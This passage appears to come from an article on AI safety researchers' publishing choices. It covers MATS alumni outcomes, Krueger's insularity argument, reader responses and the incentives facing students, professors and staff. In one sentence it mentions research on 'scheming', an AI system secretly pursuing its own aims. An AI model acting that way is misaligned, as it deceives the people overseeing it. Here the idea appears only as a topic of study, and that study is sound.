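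Many MATS alumni seem to have found such jobs without a main-track paper. According to MATS (2026), 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, about two thirds of the 106 respondents had published something since the programme, but only about a third reported a paper at a top conference. The latest cohorts had had little time to publish, but even among earlier cohorts only about 40% reported a top-conference paper. These results probably make the programme look better than it is, since alumni chose whether to answer. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents credited better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

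Some employers can also watch people work before hiring them. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of research fellows joined the company full-time, according to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, another events listing. A four-month fellowship gives the company much better evidence about a candidate than the name of the conference where they published.

This explains why a researcher might not care about venue, but not why they would prefer a workshop. It also may not hold for every company. Miserocchi and colleagues found in their ICLR study that having a main-track paper accepted made researchers more likely to move to a large technology firm, though few of the authors they studied worked on safety. Some public employers also publish at major machine learning conferences. The UK's AI Security Institute presented ten papers at NeurIPS 2025 and helped host a workshop there, according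 to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

### The argument about insularity

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged safety researchers outside universities and the large AI companies to publish at machine learning conferences. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) gives a stylised account of their responses. First they said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he replied that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. He suggested they learn or hire help, and they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

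Krueger concluded that funders should insist on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing creates a "moat" around a research area, because newcomers have to approach the people already in it and more skilled competitors stay away.

Several readers rejected the moat theory. One pointed out that anyone can link to a forum post. Another said that publishing only on forums makes it easier for others to take people's ideas and get the citations. A simpler explanation is that academic publishing really isn't worth the time, or that researchers exaggerate the effort because they find it boring. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. The incentive he described may be real, but he gave no evidence that it influences what people do.

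Whether publishing is worth the time is harder to settle. One commenter thought that for some projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut the useful research by half or more, and that safety researchers in computer science departments already reach the wider field. Another, who writes for both forums and journals, replied that reviewers would quickly find serious flaws in much forum work, because it repeats research its authors don't know about or isn't fully thought through. The benefits of publishing also go mostly to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. This commenter recommended starting with arXiv, which brings many of the benefits without the work of peer review, though authors get less feedback.

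The people Krueger described avoided both workshops and main tracks. Presenting a workshop paper partly addresses his complaint, because any machine learning researcher at the conference can visit the poster. But the visitors probably already care about the subject.

Transformer, whose main funder also pays for a lot of safety research, argues that insularity deprives the field of scrutiny and public trust. It reports that language processing researchers complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. It also cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. That paper warns that a close-knit group may over-interpret such behaviour, as researchers who taught language to apes did 50 years ago. Peer review and formal training help scientists earn public trust, and a field without them can't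 rely on it.

Readers disagreed about whether this is still true. In replies collected by Transformer, one called the criticism a few years out of date, pointing to the variety of companies, institutes, universities and non-profits that now study safety. The same reader doubted that academia is any less insular. Another said most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, but the programme's own alumni survey doesn't support that claim. Someone who runs a safety programme, however, agreed that the field hurries and doesn't check its assumptions rigorously enough.

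Safety research has grown in the main tracks, both from dedicated safety organisations and from elsewhere, which supports the reader who called the criticism out of date. Peer review is also an unreliable filter, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. But a reviewer from language processing can misjudge borderline papers and still notice that someone published the same method in 2015. An author who stays on the forums may never get that reviewer's comments.

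Outsiders have also begun to study the safety community. PhilEvents' *CFP* for a first "Critical AI Safety Workshop" asks for work on the field's methods, funding, lobbying and recruitment. Safety researchers who publish in venues those scholars read would at least have their own account of their work on record.

### Students, professors and staff

Doctoral students probably gain the most from workshops. They need early criticism, something to show before an application deadline, and contacts who might later write them recommendation letters. They can also turn a workshop paper into a main-track paper before they look for a faculty job. An archival paper at SaTML or FAccT is a riskier choice for students who have no main-track papers yet, unless they want to join that conference's research community.

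Assistant professors get less from another workshop paper, because many tenure rules give it little or no credit. But they often publish with students, and a workshop that helps a student can be worthwhile for the supervisor too. Assistant professors also need senior researchers at other institutions to know their work well enough to assess it for tenure, which is a reason to publish at SaTML or FAccT as well as in the main tracks.

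Staff at companies and non-profits don't need papers for tenure, so the time a paper takes and their employer's permission to publish matter more. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A workshop's lighter peer review doesn't remove that obstacle. It affects staff who might later apply for a professorship the most, because a hiring committee can judge only the work their employer let them publish.
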